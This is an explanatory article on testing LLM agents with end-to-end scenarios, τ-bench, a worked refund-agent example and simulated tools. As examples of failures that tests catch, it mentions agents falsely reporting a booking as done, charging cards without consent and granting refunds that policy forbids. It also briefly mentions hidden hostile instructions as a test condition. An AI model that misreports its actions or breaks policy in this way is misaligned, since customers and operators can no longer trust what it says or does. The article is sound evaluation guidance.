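# Testing LLM agents with end-to-end scenarios, simulated tools and trace inspection

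## What a test of an LLM agent consists of

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it act on other systems, for example to query a customer database, issue a payment, edit a file or search the web. The agent works through a task in many steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Because an agent changes the systems it works with, reading its answers is a poor way to test it. A tester has to set up a situation, let the agent act in it, and examine the result and the steps the agent took.

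### The agent loop

A model only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. Suppose an airline's agent books flights, and a customer asks for a seat from Boston to Denver on Friday. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call, with the arguments each one takes. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a function, here a flight search, and fills in the two cities and the date. The scaffold parses that text, runs the search and appends the result, say six flights with prices, to the conversation. It then sends the longer conversation back to the model, which may produce another tool call or a message asking the customer which flight to book. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message with no tool call, the customer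 leaves, or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

The model receives only what the scaffold passes to it, so its results depend a good deal on which tools the scaffold offers, how it shortens a conversation that has grown too long, and whether it retries a failed call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to agent testing from the AI company, points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the scaffold (which it calls the "agent harness") together. A score earned with one scaffold therefore does not carry over to another, even if the model is the same. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tested agents on a large collection of bank documents. Its announcement, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, reports that models did better when they could explore the documents freely through a command line than when the scaffold offered only a search by similarity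 of meaning, though they responded more slowly with the command line.

### The parts of a test

A scenario is one test case, consisting of a starting state, a goal, the rules that apply and the conditions for success. For the flight agent, the starting state is a database of Friday's flights and a customer account, and the goal is to book the seat to Denver. One rule might be that the agent must get the customer's consent before charging a card. The run succeeds if the database ends with exactly one reservation, on the flight the customer chose.

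A run is one attempt by the agent at one scenario, and it produces a trace and an end state. The trace is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, tool results and whatever part of the model's reasoning is available. The end state is the condition of the databases, files and other systems when the run stops. A grader, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, scores some aspect of the trace or the end state, and a scenario can have several graders. The test harness is the software that sets up scenarios, runs the agent, records the trace and applies the graders. Unlike the scaffold, it is not deployed with the agent.

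An agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked when the reservations table is empty. Anthropic uses this example to distinguish what an agent reports from what it has done. A grader that checks only the agent's last message would pass this run. One that queries the reservations table would fail it, but the query doesn't show why the booking is missing, so the tester has to read the trace. The booking tool may have returned a payment error and the model confirmed the booking anyway, or the agent may never have called the tool, and these faults need different fixes. An agent can also make the right reservation but charge the customer's card without asking, which only the trace shows.

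### Why single answers are not enough

Tests of earlier language models mostly consisted of one prompt, one response and a check on the response. The first tests of tool use were similar. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes them as fairly simple one-step interactions in which the model had to pick the right function and fill in parameters that the test stated explicitly. A model can do very well on these tests and still fail at whole tasks, because a whole task gives it many chances to go wrong.

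If each of a run's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never repairs an error, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would then complete about 55% of 30-step runs (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). To complete 90% of them, it would need to get about 99.65% of its steps right.

Both assumptions are false of real agents. Independence means that the chance of success at step 12 is the same whatever happened in steps 1 to 11. Sierra reports that in its tests of voice agents, once the agent mishears a caller's name or email address, authentication fails and so does everything after it. If 98% is the average over all steps of all runs, such clustering makes the formula too pessimistic, because errors concentrated in a few runs leave more runs with none. In the extreme case, where the 30 steps of a run all succeed or all fail together, 98%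 of runs succeed. The exact chance of an error-free run is the product of 30 conditional probabilities, each the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. This calculation does not require independence.

Recovery also raises the figure. An agent that gets an empty search result and tries a better query loses only a little time. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and about 74% of 30-step runs succeed. Agents differ a lot in how well they recover. In a comparison of thousands of traces, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* found that the strongest agents searched the company's documents again whenever the customer brought up something new, while the weakest searched once at the start and worked from whatever they had found. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, cannot be repaired.

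The calculation shows that even a high success rate per step does not determine the success rate per run, so testers have to run whole tasks to find it. The 55% figure is not a forecast for any particular agent.

### End-to-end tests and step-level checks

An end-to-end test runs a scenario from start to finish and judges the result, which shows whether the agent works. A step-level check helps show why an agent fails by looking at one point along the way, for instance whether the agent read the fare rules before quoting a price or passed the right date to the search tool. End-to-end results alone are not enough, because they can miss errors made along the way. Yehudai and colleagues point out that τ-bench, Sierra's widely used test of customer-service agents, gives a single verdict per task, which misses policy violations and errors in the flow of the dialogue. But a step-level check that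 requires one sequence of tool calls will fail an agent that reached the right result by another legitimate route.

A tester can also learn why agents fail by running the same scenarios again with one difficulty removed. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, did this with technical-support tasks in which the agent has to talk a customer through a repair. When they removed the customer and gave the agent direct control of every tool, success rates were around 20 percentage points higher. This difference measures the difficulty of guiding another person, separately from that of working out the repair. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, removed the need to search by giving agents the exact documents that each banking task required. The best score rose from 25.5% to 39.7%. Finding the right documents was therefore an obstacle, but most runs failed even when agents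 had them.

### τ-bench, a worked specimen

τ-bench (the Greek letter is tau) contains all the parts described above, and its successive versions show how this kind of test has developed. Sierra released the first version in June 2024, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each of the two settings, or domains, has a policy document that the agent must follow, a database, and a set of tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, working from written instructions that the agent never sees.

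In one airline task, the simulated customer wants to change their most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent cannot make the change, the customer wants it to cancel the ticket and book a new one. Under the policy, a basic economy ticket cannot be changed and can be cancelled only within 24 hours of booking. The customer's ticket is basic economy and was booked at 18:00 the previous day. The scenario sets the current time at 15:00, 21 hours after booking, so the agent should refuse the change, cancel the ticket and make a new booking. The agent has to work this out by looking up the reservation, applying both rules and calculating the time since booking, all while talking to the customer.

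The grader then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task calls for. It does not score how pleasant or persuasive the conversation was.

In the 2024 version, the simulated customer could talk to the agent but could not take actions. This made it a poor model of technical support, where the customer often has to restart the phone or change a setting. τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for inspecting and operating a mock phone. Barres and colleagues describe this setup as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which several players act on a shared state and each sees only part of it. The state consists of the agent's database, the user's database and the interaction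 history. At each turn, one player calls a tool or sends a message, and a reward function gives the overall state a value between 0 and 1.

Barres and colleagues also changed how they made the tasks. Each small problem, such as a phone left in airplane mode, comes with functions that create the fault, fix it and test whether the service works again. A program combined these problems into 2,285 tasks, from which they drew a balanced set of 114. Because each fault comes with its fix, the program can confirm that every task has a solution and that partial solutions fail.

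τ³-bench followed in March 2026. Its banking domain does away with the convenience of a single policy document. The rules lie scattered across 698 documents, and so do 51 of the tools: the agent cannot use one of these until it has found the document that mentions it. Shi and colleagues count an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls per task, with a maximum of 33 calls. The release also corrected many of the older tasks, with more than 75 fixes by the count in EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, the documentation of another testing tool.

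| Domain | Added | Tasks | What the agent works with | Who can call tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2024 | 115 | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | agent |
| Airline | 2024 | 50 | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | agent |
| Telecom | 2025 | 114 | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans | agent and user |
| Banking | 2026 | 97 | 698 documents and a bank database | agent and, in some tasks, user |

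The other addition in τ³-bench was speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulates a caller with a choice of accents and background noises, who can talk at the same time as the agent. The tasks and database checks stay the same, so voice and text results can be compared directly. By Sierra's figures, text agents at launch passed about 85% of tasks when they reasoned before answering and about 54% when they didn't, while voice agents passed between 26% and 38% under realistic conditions. The gap has narrowed quickly, with the best voice score reaching 67% by April 2026, according to Sierra's *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks*.

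The older text domains have become fairly easy. When τ²-bench came out, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks. GPT-5, released later in 2025, passed 94% of them in a run published in *Tau2*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals benchmark collection. It also passed 83% of the retail tasks and 58% of the airline tasks, though the airline score has a standard error of 7 points because there are so few airline tasks. Sierra now describes scores above 80% as routine for leading models in all three domains. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, still runs the airline tasks, but uses them to detect differences between providers rather than models. The top score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* listing on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, from GPT-5.1, by then an old model.

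Banking remains harder. The best model passed 25.5% of tasks at launch in March 2026, and no configuration had more than a 13.4% chance of passing the same task four times in a row. GPT-5.5 later raised the single-run pass rate to 37.4% in Sierra's own tests. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 51.3%. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. Sierra and Artificial Analysis ran their tests separately, so the rise from 37% to 51% may be partly due to differences in set-up.

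The 51.3% may also understate what the newest models can do, because Artificial Analysis dropped the banking tasks from its main index in September 2026 and may not have run every later model on them. It replaced them with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 unpublished tasks that span several simulated business applications. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this benchmark with partial credit for the objectives it met, but it met every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of tasks.

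## Writing a test scenario

Public benchmarks such as τ-bench are set in invented companies. A good score on one does not show that an agent can apply a particular shop's rules with that shop's tools, so the people responsible for the agent also need their own scenarios. To write one, they pick a situation worth testing, set the starting state, write down what the customer wants and knows, state the rules and define success. They then work out a solution, to prove that an agent can pass, and ask two people who know the business to judge the scenario independently.

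### Where scenarios come from

The most useful situations to test are often ones the agent has already got wrong. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks a team makes by hand before each release, then going through the bug tracker and the support queue, prioritizing the failures that affect users most. Traces of the agent's runs are another source. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading them and taking notes before sorting the failures into five to ten themes, because a ready-made list of failure types can leave out the most common ones in a particular system. No controlled experiment shows that this method improves agents, and the usual advice to begin with at least 100 traces isn't based on any measurement.

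A real failure comes with many details that did not contribute to it. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* advises testers to reproduce the failure with the simplest test that still fails, and to keep multiple conversation turns only if the failure depends on them.

A new agent has no past failures to build scenarios from, so its testers have to work from the policy document. For each rule, they can write a case where it applies and a case where it doesn't. Some programs automate this. EdgeGen, one of several that *SENTINEL* (2026) describes, uses a company's database to generate edge cases that risk breaking its compliance rules. Policy documents rarely cover what happens when something goes wrong around the agent, though. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists situations that a balanced set should also include, such as network failures, conflicting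 instructions, out-of-date data and hostile instructions hidden in outside material. It also recommends keeping a written record of which conditions the scenarios cover and which they miss.

### The refund agent

Suppose the support staff at an online shop notice that once their refund agent has granted one refund, it tends to grant the customer's next request too, even when the policy forbids it. They write a scenario to reproduce this. A customer called Ruth Petersen wants $64 back for a lamp that arrived damaged 12 days ago. Once the agent has dealt with the lamp, she asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 45 days ago, which is past the shop's 30-day limit. Both requests have to stay in one conversation, because the failure occurs only after the agent has granted a refund.

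| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 15 June 2026, 10:00, stated in the agent's instructions |
| Starting state | Ruth has two orders and no refunds. Order 1041 is a lamp for $64, delivered on 3 June 2026. Order 1018 is a kettle for $28, delivered on 1 May 2026. |
| What Ruth wants | Her money back for the damaged lamp, and then for the kettle |
| What Ruth knows | Her name, her email address, what she bought and what it cost. She doesn't know the order numbers, the exact delivery dates or the refund policy. |
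| How Ruth behaves | She mentions the kettle only after the agent has dealt with the lamp. If the agent refuses a refund, she asks once for an exception and then accepts the answer. |
| Tools | `find_customer(email)` returns the customer's record and order numbers. `get_order(order_id)` returns the item, price, delivery date and refund status. `get_policy()` returns the rules below. `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays the customer. `escalate(order_id, reason)` passes a request to a member of staff and leaves the order as it is. |
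| Rules | Identify the customer by email address before discussing an order. Refund the price paid if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. Refund up to $100 per order without approval, and escalate anything larger. Decline later requests. If the customer then asks for an exception, the agent may escalate but may not issue the refund. |
| Success | Exactly one refund exists, for $64 on order 1041, and order 1018 is unchanged. |

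The starting state should leave only one reason for the correct result. The kettle costs $28, so its age is the only reason to refuse. If it cost $128, an agent could escalate the request because of the price, leave the order unchanged and pass without applying the 30-day rule. The `issue_refund` tool pays any refund the agent requests. If the shop's real tool blocks late refunds, the simulated one should block them too, but then the agent can't make the mistake this scenario tests for.

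The customer's goal should describe a problem without naming the steps that solve it. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a weak task that includes a customer's number and the exact term to look up in the payment logs. In the stronger version, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant entries and check whether other customers were affected. For the same reason, Ruth complains about a broken lamp and never gives an order number.

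The correct result can depend on what the customer knows and will accept. Sierra writes these details under separate headings for known information, unknown information and instructions. In one of its retail tasks, a customer wants to cancel an air purifier that is part of a larger order. If the agent can't remove it, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Otherwise he keeps the order. Without these fallbacks, the agent could reasonably leave the database in several different states, but the grader would accept only one. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, recommend keeping the customer's expertise out of the task instructions so that testers can run the same task with an expert and a novice and see how much expertise matters.

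In this scenario, the agent must refund the lamp and must not refund the kettle. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) formalizes this distinction with one true-or-false test for completion and another for violations. If testers record the two results separately, they can distinguish an agent that never refunded the lamp from one that refunded both items. Neither requirement prescribes an order of tool calls, so the agent may read the policy before or after it looks up the lamp. Testers can check both requirements in the final database, but they need the trace to see whether the agent identified Ruth first.

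### Checking the scenario

A reference solution is a worked solution that shows an agent can pass. Ruth's scenario has this one:

1. Call `find_customer` with Ruth's email address, which returns orders 1041 and 1018.
2. Call `get_policy`.
3. Call `get_order` for order 1041 and confirm that the lamp cost $64 and arrived 12 days ago.
4. Call `issue_refund` for order 1041 and $64.
5. When Ruth asks about the kettle, call `get_order` for order 1018 and see that it arrived 45 days ago.
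6. Decline the refund, and decline again if she asks for an exception.

A script makes these calls in the test environment, and the graders score the result. If the script fails, the fault lies in the scenario, the simulated tools or the graders. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also requires that an agent that does nothing should fail. Ruth's scenario meets this requirement because it includes the lamp. With only the kettle request, an agent that crashed at its first step would leave the order unchanged and pass. A test that passes the script and fails the inactive agent can still contain a shortcut or give away its answer, so in *ProbeAgent* a separate model looks for these faults before any agent attempts the test.

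Anthropic considers a scenario good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict and could pass it themselves. Suppose an earlier draft of the shop's policy did not mention exceptions, and in one run the agent refused to refund the kettle but escalated the request when Ruth pressed it. One expert might pass this run because the shop paid nothing, while the other might fail it because the agent escalated a request that the policy had already settled. The shop has to decide which expert is right before the scenario is ready, and its decision is recorded in the last two sentences of the rules.

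Expert review can remove a large share of candidate tasks. To produce the 2024 programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and tests of the wrong scope. According to *RealSWE* (2026), which builds on that benchmark, 500 remained.

### How a missing date makes the scenario unfair

Suppose Ruth's scenario doesn't tell the agent the date. The scenario still looks complete to its author, who knows that the lamp arrived 12 days ago. But `get_order` returns only "3 June 2026" and "1 May 2026", so the agent can't tell whether either date falls within the last 30 days. A cautious agent escalates both requests and fails because it never refunded the lamp, while a reckless one guesses that it is mid-June and passes. If the scaffold supplies the date from the computer's clock, the scenario works in June, but by September an agent that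 correctly refuses both refunds gets a failing score.

The reference solution doesn't reveal that the date is missing from the instructions. Its author already knew which refund to issue, so the script makes the right calls whether or not the agent could have worked them out. An expert attempting the task with only the agent's instructions and tools would notice at once that the date was missing. The fix is to state the date in the instructions, as the table does, and set every simulated tool's clock to the same time.

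Anthropic describes a similar flaw in Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks for agents. An audit showed that if a task required a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests checked only one location, an agent could fail through no fault of its own. The scenario's author therefore has to make sure that the agent can find everything the graders check, either in the task or by using its tools.

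### Paired cases

If every scenario in a suite contained a refund that the agent should refuse, an agent that refused everybody would get full marks. Anthropic faced a similar problem when testing whether its assistant Claude searched the web at the right times. The team wanted to prevent needless searches without weakening Claude's ability to do extensive research. It wrote some questions that require a search, such as one about the weather, and others that Claude should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, the team might have ended up with an assistant that searched for almost everything. Even with both kinds, the team needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and tests to find a good balance.

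A question about the weather differs from one about Apple in many ways, so a model could treat them differently for the wrong reason. This is less likely when two scenarios differ in only one fact. Ruth's scenario has a copy in which the kettle arrived on 20 May, 26 days before the conversation, so the correct result is two refunds. An agent that refuses to refund the kettle in both versions, or refunds it in both, is not applying the 30-day rule.

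| Change to Ruth's scenario | Correct result |
|---|---|
| None | Refund the lamp, decline the kettle |
| The kettle arrived 26 days ago | Refund both |
| The kettle arrived exactly 30 days ago | Refund both |
| The kettle arrived 31 days ago | Refund the lamp, decline the kettle |
| The lamp cost $164 | Escalate the lamp, decline the kettle |

Testers can also score each pair as a unit, counting it as a pass only when the agent passes both versions. Suppose a suite has ten pairs like this, and an agent always refunds the lamp and always refuses the kettle. Its score is zero under this method, even though it passes ten of the 20 scenarios.

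### Generated scenarios

Writing good scenarios by hand is slow. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office work, points out that scenarios taken from real requests cover only what those requests happened to contain. Programs and language models can generate many more scenarios, and testers can control their difficulty and mix.

For the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, Sierra wrote a collection of small faults and had a program combine them. Each fault has a set-up function that breaks something, a fix, and one or more assertions, conditions that must hold once the problem is solved. The set-up function may change anything in the databases, but the fix may use only tools that the agent or the customer has. In one task, the set-up functions turn on the phone's airplane mode and dislodge its SIM card. The assertion is that the phone has service, so the agent must get the customer both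 to turn airplane mode off and to reseat the card.

Sierra sorted the faults into 15 groups, with faults that exclude each other in the same group, and the program takes at most one fault from each. If group i contains nᵢ faults, there are (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₃ + 1)… − 1 combinations of at least one fault, so three groups of two faults give 26. Further rules drop combinations that don't fit the customer's complaint. Some faults have no fix. *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, a walk-through of the benchmark's code, gives the example of a SIM card locked with a PIN, where the agent should hand the customer over to a person. The number of faults also roughly controls difficulty. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini failed nearly every task that needed more than seven actions.

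This method works well for phones because the fixes don't interfere with each other, so the solution to a combined task is a list of the separate fixes. But one refund rule can override another. The agent should escalate a refund request for an order over $100 and refuse one for an order older than 30 days. If the order is both, the agent should only refuse, at least until the customer asks for an exception. A program that combined refund problems would have to work out the correct result from the policy each time.

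In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the tasks and a database to keep the model accurate. They first built a complete database for each of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A model filled each table after the ones it depended on, with artists before albums and albums before songs, so that no record could refer to something that didn't exist. Together the three databases have 76,317 rows, and every task for a product starts from the same data.

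To create a task, another model explores a copy of the database, changes some records and then writes the request a user would have made to get that result. The difference between the database before and after is the correct answer. A rewriting step removes details the user wouldn't know. For example, the request mentions "the unavailable songs in my favorites", and the agent has to find out which songs those are. Three models then attempt the task, and Zheng and colleagues keep it only if at least two reproduce the recorded change. They also drop tasks that a weak model solves easily, which left 323 tasks. The best agent, Kimi K3, passed 73.8% of its runs when they published the benchmark in July 2026.

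The three checking models had direct access to the database, which the agents under test did not. Their agreement is evidence that the recorded answer matches the request, but it doesn't show that an agent with ordinary tools could find the answer. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, also wrote the tasks, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. But direct access also lets a model write harder tasks than it could solve with the agent's tools. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) points out that a model has to solve a task to write its reference solution, so its ability limits how hard the tasks can be.

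Generated scenarios can also cover tool combinations that human authors overlook. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) argues that writing a story first and then deriving the tool calls covers only a narrow range of combinations. Its method starts with the tools instead. A simple statistical model proposed sequences of tools, choosing each tool according to the two before it. A language model judged whether each sequence could solve a realistic request, and the statistical model learned from these verdicts. By the end, 86.7% of its sequences for the airline domain were plausible, compared with 6.7% when it chose tools at random. Language models then turned a varied selection of the sequences into complete tasks for three of τ²-bench's domains, at about $2.50 per task. The proportion of distinct tool combinations rose by as much as 111%.

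The new tasks were also much harder. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash passed 87% of the original retail tasks and 55% of the new ones. Keren and colleagues take such drops as a sign that high scores on the old tasks often don't reflect robust ability. But they had also deliberately made the new tasks harder, with vaguer, less cooperative customers and misleading database records. In a separate comparison, these changes alone lowered success rates by 36% to 55%, so the drop does not show that agents struggle with unfamiliar combinations of tools.

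Generated requests may not resemble real ones, which can mislead testers. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared real and synthetic questions sent to a working document-search system. The real questions averaged seven words, while the synthetic ones had 10 to 20 and used a richer vocabulary. Judging by the synthetic questions, over 90% of searches needed extra help from a language model, but with real questions the figure was 27.8%. That system was not an agent, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agents, but the same mismatch can easily occur in a refund scenario. A generated Ruth might explain her complaint in three clear sentences, while many real customers would write "lamp broken want refund".

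Several methods reduce this problem. *A Decade in a Day* bases its tasks on official tutorials and user discussions. *MCP-Bench* (2025) filters out tasks that nobody would need, then rewrites the rest as vaguer requests. Huang and colleagues start from an observed failure and generate new tasks that keep its suspected cause but change the setting, the data or the output format. The risk is greatest when the generator has no information about users. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri and Vemula, 2026) generates scenarios only from the descriptions of an agent's tools. It achieved complete coverage of small and medium-sized sets of tools, but a description of `issue_refund` doesn't show that customers tend to bring up a second order after getting a refund.

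### How many scenarios to write

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple scenarios from real failures a good start. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent often have large effects. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes starting with about 20 queries, when one change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 scenarios, that is a rise from 6 passes to 16, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

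Later improvements are smaller. If a change raises the success rate from 80% to 84%, a suite of 50 scenarios goes from 40 passes to 42, and the same agent could easily vary that much between runs. To detect an improvement half as large, a tester needs roughly four times as many scenarios. The scenarios also have to differ from one another. Fifty versions of Ruth's scenario with other products and prices would measure precisely whether the agent applies the 30-day rule, but they would not test how it behaves when `find_customer` returns two people with the same name.

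Testers who choose scenarios from past failures collect the hard cases, so an agent that passes 60% of them may handle nearly all of its ordinary requests correctly. To estimate the agent's success rate with customers, testers would need a random sample of real requests, because adding more hard cases doesn't make the suite representative.

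## Replacing real tools with simulated ones

The refund agent's `issue_refund` tool pays out real money. If the shop tested the agent with it, each run of Ruth Petersen's scenario would cost $64, and every run after the first would start with the lamp already refunded. Testers therefore usually replace the real tool with a simulated one. The agent sees the same name, arguments and response format, but the harness sends its calls to the simulated tool. Everything the agent learns about the customer and her orders then comes from the simulation, so an error in it can make a good agent fail or a bad one pass.

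### Five ways to answer a tool call

| Arrangement | What answers the call | Cost | Repeatability | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | The production system | Nothing to build, but fees, rate limits and real side effects | Low, because data and interfaces change | Complete | The service changes or goes down between runs |
| Isolated copy | The same software with separate test data | Hosting, licences and a reset before every run | High if the reset is complete | High, though test data tend to be tidier | Data left over from one run affect the next |
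| Hand-coded simulation | A program that reads and changes a small database | Programming for each tool, then almost nothing per run | Exact | As good as the programmer's knowledge of the real tool | The program lacks a rule or error that the real tool has |
| Replay | Responses recorded from the real tool | One recorded run, then almost nothing | Exact for recorded calls | Complete for recorded calls | A valid call has no recording |
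| Language model | A model that reads the tool's description and writes a response | Little to build, but a model fee for every call | Low unless the harness stores the responses | Plausible, often wrong in detail | A response contradicts an earlier one |

Live services can change enough to make a benchmark unreliable. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, rechecked ToolBench, a benchmark built on a large collection of online APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), and found that only 44.4% of the API calls still succeeded. When they disabled more of the working tools, the same agents scored much lower, so a falling score on such a benchmark may have nothing to do with the agent. According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), most tool-use benchmarks simulate their APIs because of this instability. *LiveMCPBench* instead builds a set of working tools on the Model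 Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, which it considers stable enough for the purpose.

An isolated copy of the real software avoids the side effects and keeps the validation rules and error messages, which people tend to forget when they write a simulation. Many payment providers offer a test mode of this kind. The harness has to restore the copy before each run. If an earlier run's refund for the lamp is still there, Ruth's scenario ends with two refunds and a correct agent fails. Some services, such as messaging and social media applications, are hard to copy because they depend on personal accounts and private data.

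τ-bench uses hand-coded simulation. This approach works for a wide range of tools because almost any tool call amounts to reading from or writing to a database, as Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*. They sorted more than 30,000 APIs into over 1,000 domains, gave each domain a database structure, and generated Python code for the tools. They also did this for τ-bench's domains and found by inspection that the generated code was highly consistent with the official version. Programming the tools used to take the most effort, and automatic generation has reduced it.

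A tester can also handle each tool differently. The refund policy doesn't change during a run, so a recorded response is enough for `get_policy`. But `get_order` and `issue_refund` have to share the same data, or the agent will issue a refund and then find no record of it when it looks up the order.

### A simulated refund tool

The shop's `issue_refund` takes about 20 lines:

```
function issue_refund(order_id, amount):

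    # 1. Validate the arguments
    if order_id is not text or amount is not a number:
        return error("invalid argument type")
    if amount <= 0:
        return error("amount must be positive")

    # 2. Check the order, and any limits the real tool enforces
    order = db.orders.find(order_id)
    if order does not exist:
        return error("order not found")
    for limit in ENFORCED_LIMITS:        # empty for this shop
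        if limit.forbids(order, amount, clock.now):
            return error(limit.message)

    # 3. Change the database
    refund = { id: db.next_refund_id(), order: order_id,
               amount: amount, time: clock.now }
    db.refunds.add(refund)

    # 4. Return a result
    return success(refund.id, order_id, amount)
```

All the checks run before the change, so a rejected call leaves the database as it was. `ENFORCED_LIMITS` is empty because the shop's real tool enforces neither the 30-day rule nor the $100 limit and leaves both to the agent. A programmer who has just read the policy might add both to the simulated tool. The agent could then try to refund the kettle, get an error, apologize to Ruth and pass the test, even though the same call to the real tool would have paid her $28.

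The clock is fixed at 10:00 on 15 June 2026 and refund numbers come from a counter, so two runs with the same calls end with identical databases. `get_order` looks up refunds in `db.refunds` on every call instead of storing a refund status, so after the agent refunds the lamp, `get_order("1041")` shows a $64 refund. If the agent then refunds the kettle too, the grader finds a second row in the table.

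### Why replay breaks

Replay needs none of this code. The harness records each call and its response during a run with the real tools, then returns the recorded response when an agent makes the same call again. If the shop records the reference solution for Ruth's scenario, it has responses for `find_customer`, `get_policy`, `get_order` for both orders, and `issue_refund` for the lamp.

An agent under test declines to refund the kettle. Ruth asks for an exception, and the agent calls `escalate("1018", "customer requests an exception")`. The rules allow this, but the reference solution never did it, so the harness has no recorded response to return. If it returns an error, the agent may tell Ruth that the system is down, or give up on the escalation and refund her. If it returns the nearest recorded response, the agent gets the result of a different call. In both cases the outcome depends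 more on the recording than on the agent. Recording an escalation as well would not fully solve the problem, because every agent words the reason differently and an exact comparison of arguments would still find no match.

Replaying recorded calls can also mislead an agent. The recording of `get_order("1041")` was made before the refund. If a careful agent checks the order again after issuing the refund, replay returns the old response, which shows no refund. The agent may conclude that the refund failed and issue it again. Matching calls by their position in the run would avoid this, but an agent that looked up the lamp before reading the policy would then receive the policy in response to its lamp lookup.

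*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines replay with real tools. The program records a run, then replays the stored responses while the agent's calls match the recorded ones, and sends calls to the real tools once they differ. This works well for reproducing a failure up to the step where it happened. If the tools change data, though, the harness must also put the real system in the state the replayed calls would have produced. For example, a replayed `issue_refund` moves no money, so a live `get_order` would not show the refund.

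### Language models as simulated tools

A language model can simulate a tool by answering calls for which nobody has recorded or programmed a response. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which used a model to emulate tools so that researchers could look for risky behaviour in agents without building each tool or running the agents on real ones.

StableToolBench followed in 2024 to keep ToolBench usable as its APIs disappeared. When an agent makes a call, the system first looks for a stored response to the same API and arguments. If there is none, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the API's documentation and up to five recorded calls. The system stores the result, and by February 2024 it held about 165,000 responses after filtering. Storing invented responses makes them repeatable, including their mistakes. Its successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*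 (2025), replaced the general-purpose model with one trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs.

Tool responses invented by a model can contradict each other because there may be no database behind them. For example, when an agent looks up order 1041, the model might reply that the lamp cost $64 and arrived on 3 June. The agent issues a refund and looks up the order again. The model now has to repeat the invented price and date and add the refund. It can't do this if its prompt leaves out the earlier calls, and even if they are included, it has to find the relevant ones and work out what `issue_refund` changed. It might return a delivery date of 5 June or omit the refund. If the agent then behaves oddly, it is reacting to a fault in the test. A glaring contradiction may also show the agent that its environment is simulated. Storing responses doesn't help, since the stored answer for order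 1041 predates the refund.

Newer systems add checks and some form of memory. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits each call into a validation stage and a response stage. During validation, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types. A language model then looks for subtler problems, such as arguments that conflict with each other or with the recorded state of the task. Only valid calls reach the response stage, where the model writes an answer that must agree with that state. For example, if the state shows that a flight is full, the booking tool must report that no seat is available.

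Castellani and colleagues tested the simulator with four kinds of call: calls with missing or mistyped arguments, well-formed calls that break one of the tool's rules, valid calls about something new, and valid calls whose correct answer is already in the recorded state. They also compared its responses with those of 20 coded tools from the ACEBench benchmark. The simulator matched the code in 151 of 161 cases, or 94%. Most mismatches arose because the simulator and the code performed their checks in a different order, for example checking authentication before or after the arguments. A second model, which judges whether a response is correct, was right in 680 of 698 cases. Castellani and colleagues used this second model to discard tools that the simulator handled badly, which reduced their collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883.

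*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator in which agents can rehearse a task before using the real tools. The simulator combines coded rules with a model and keeps a short written summary of the task's state, which a model updates after every call. If the summary lists three apples in a shopping cart and the agent removes one, the next summary lists two.

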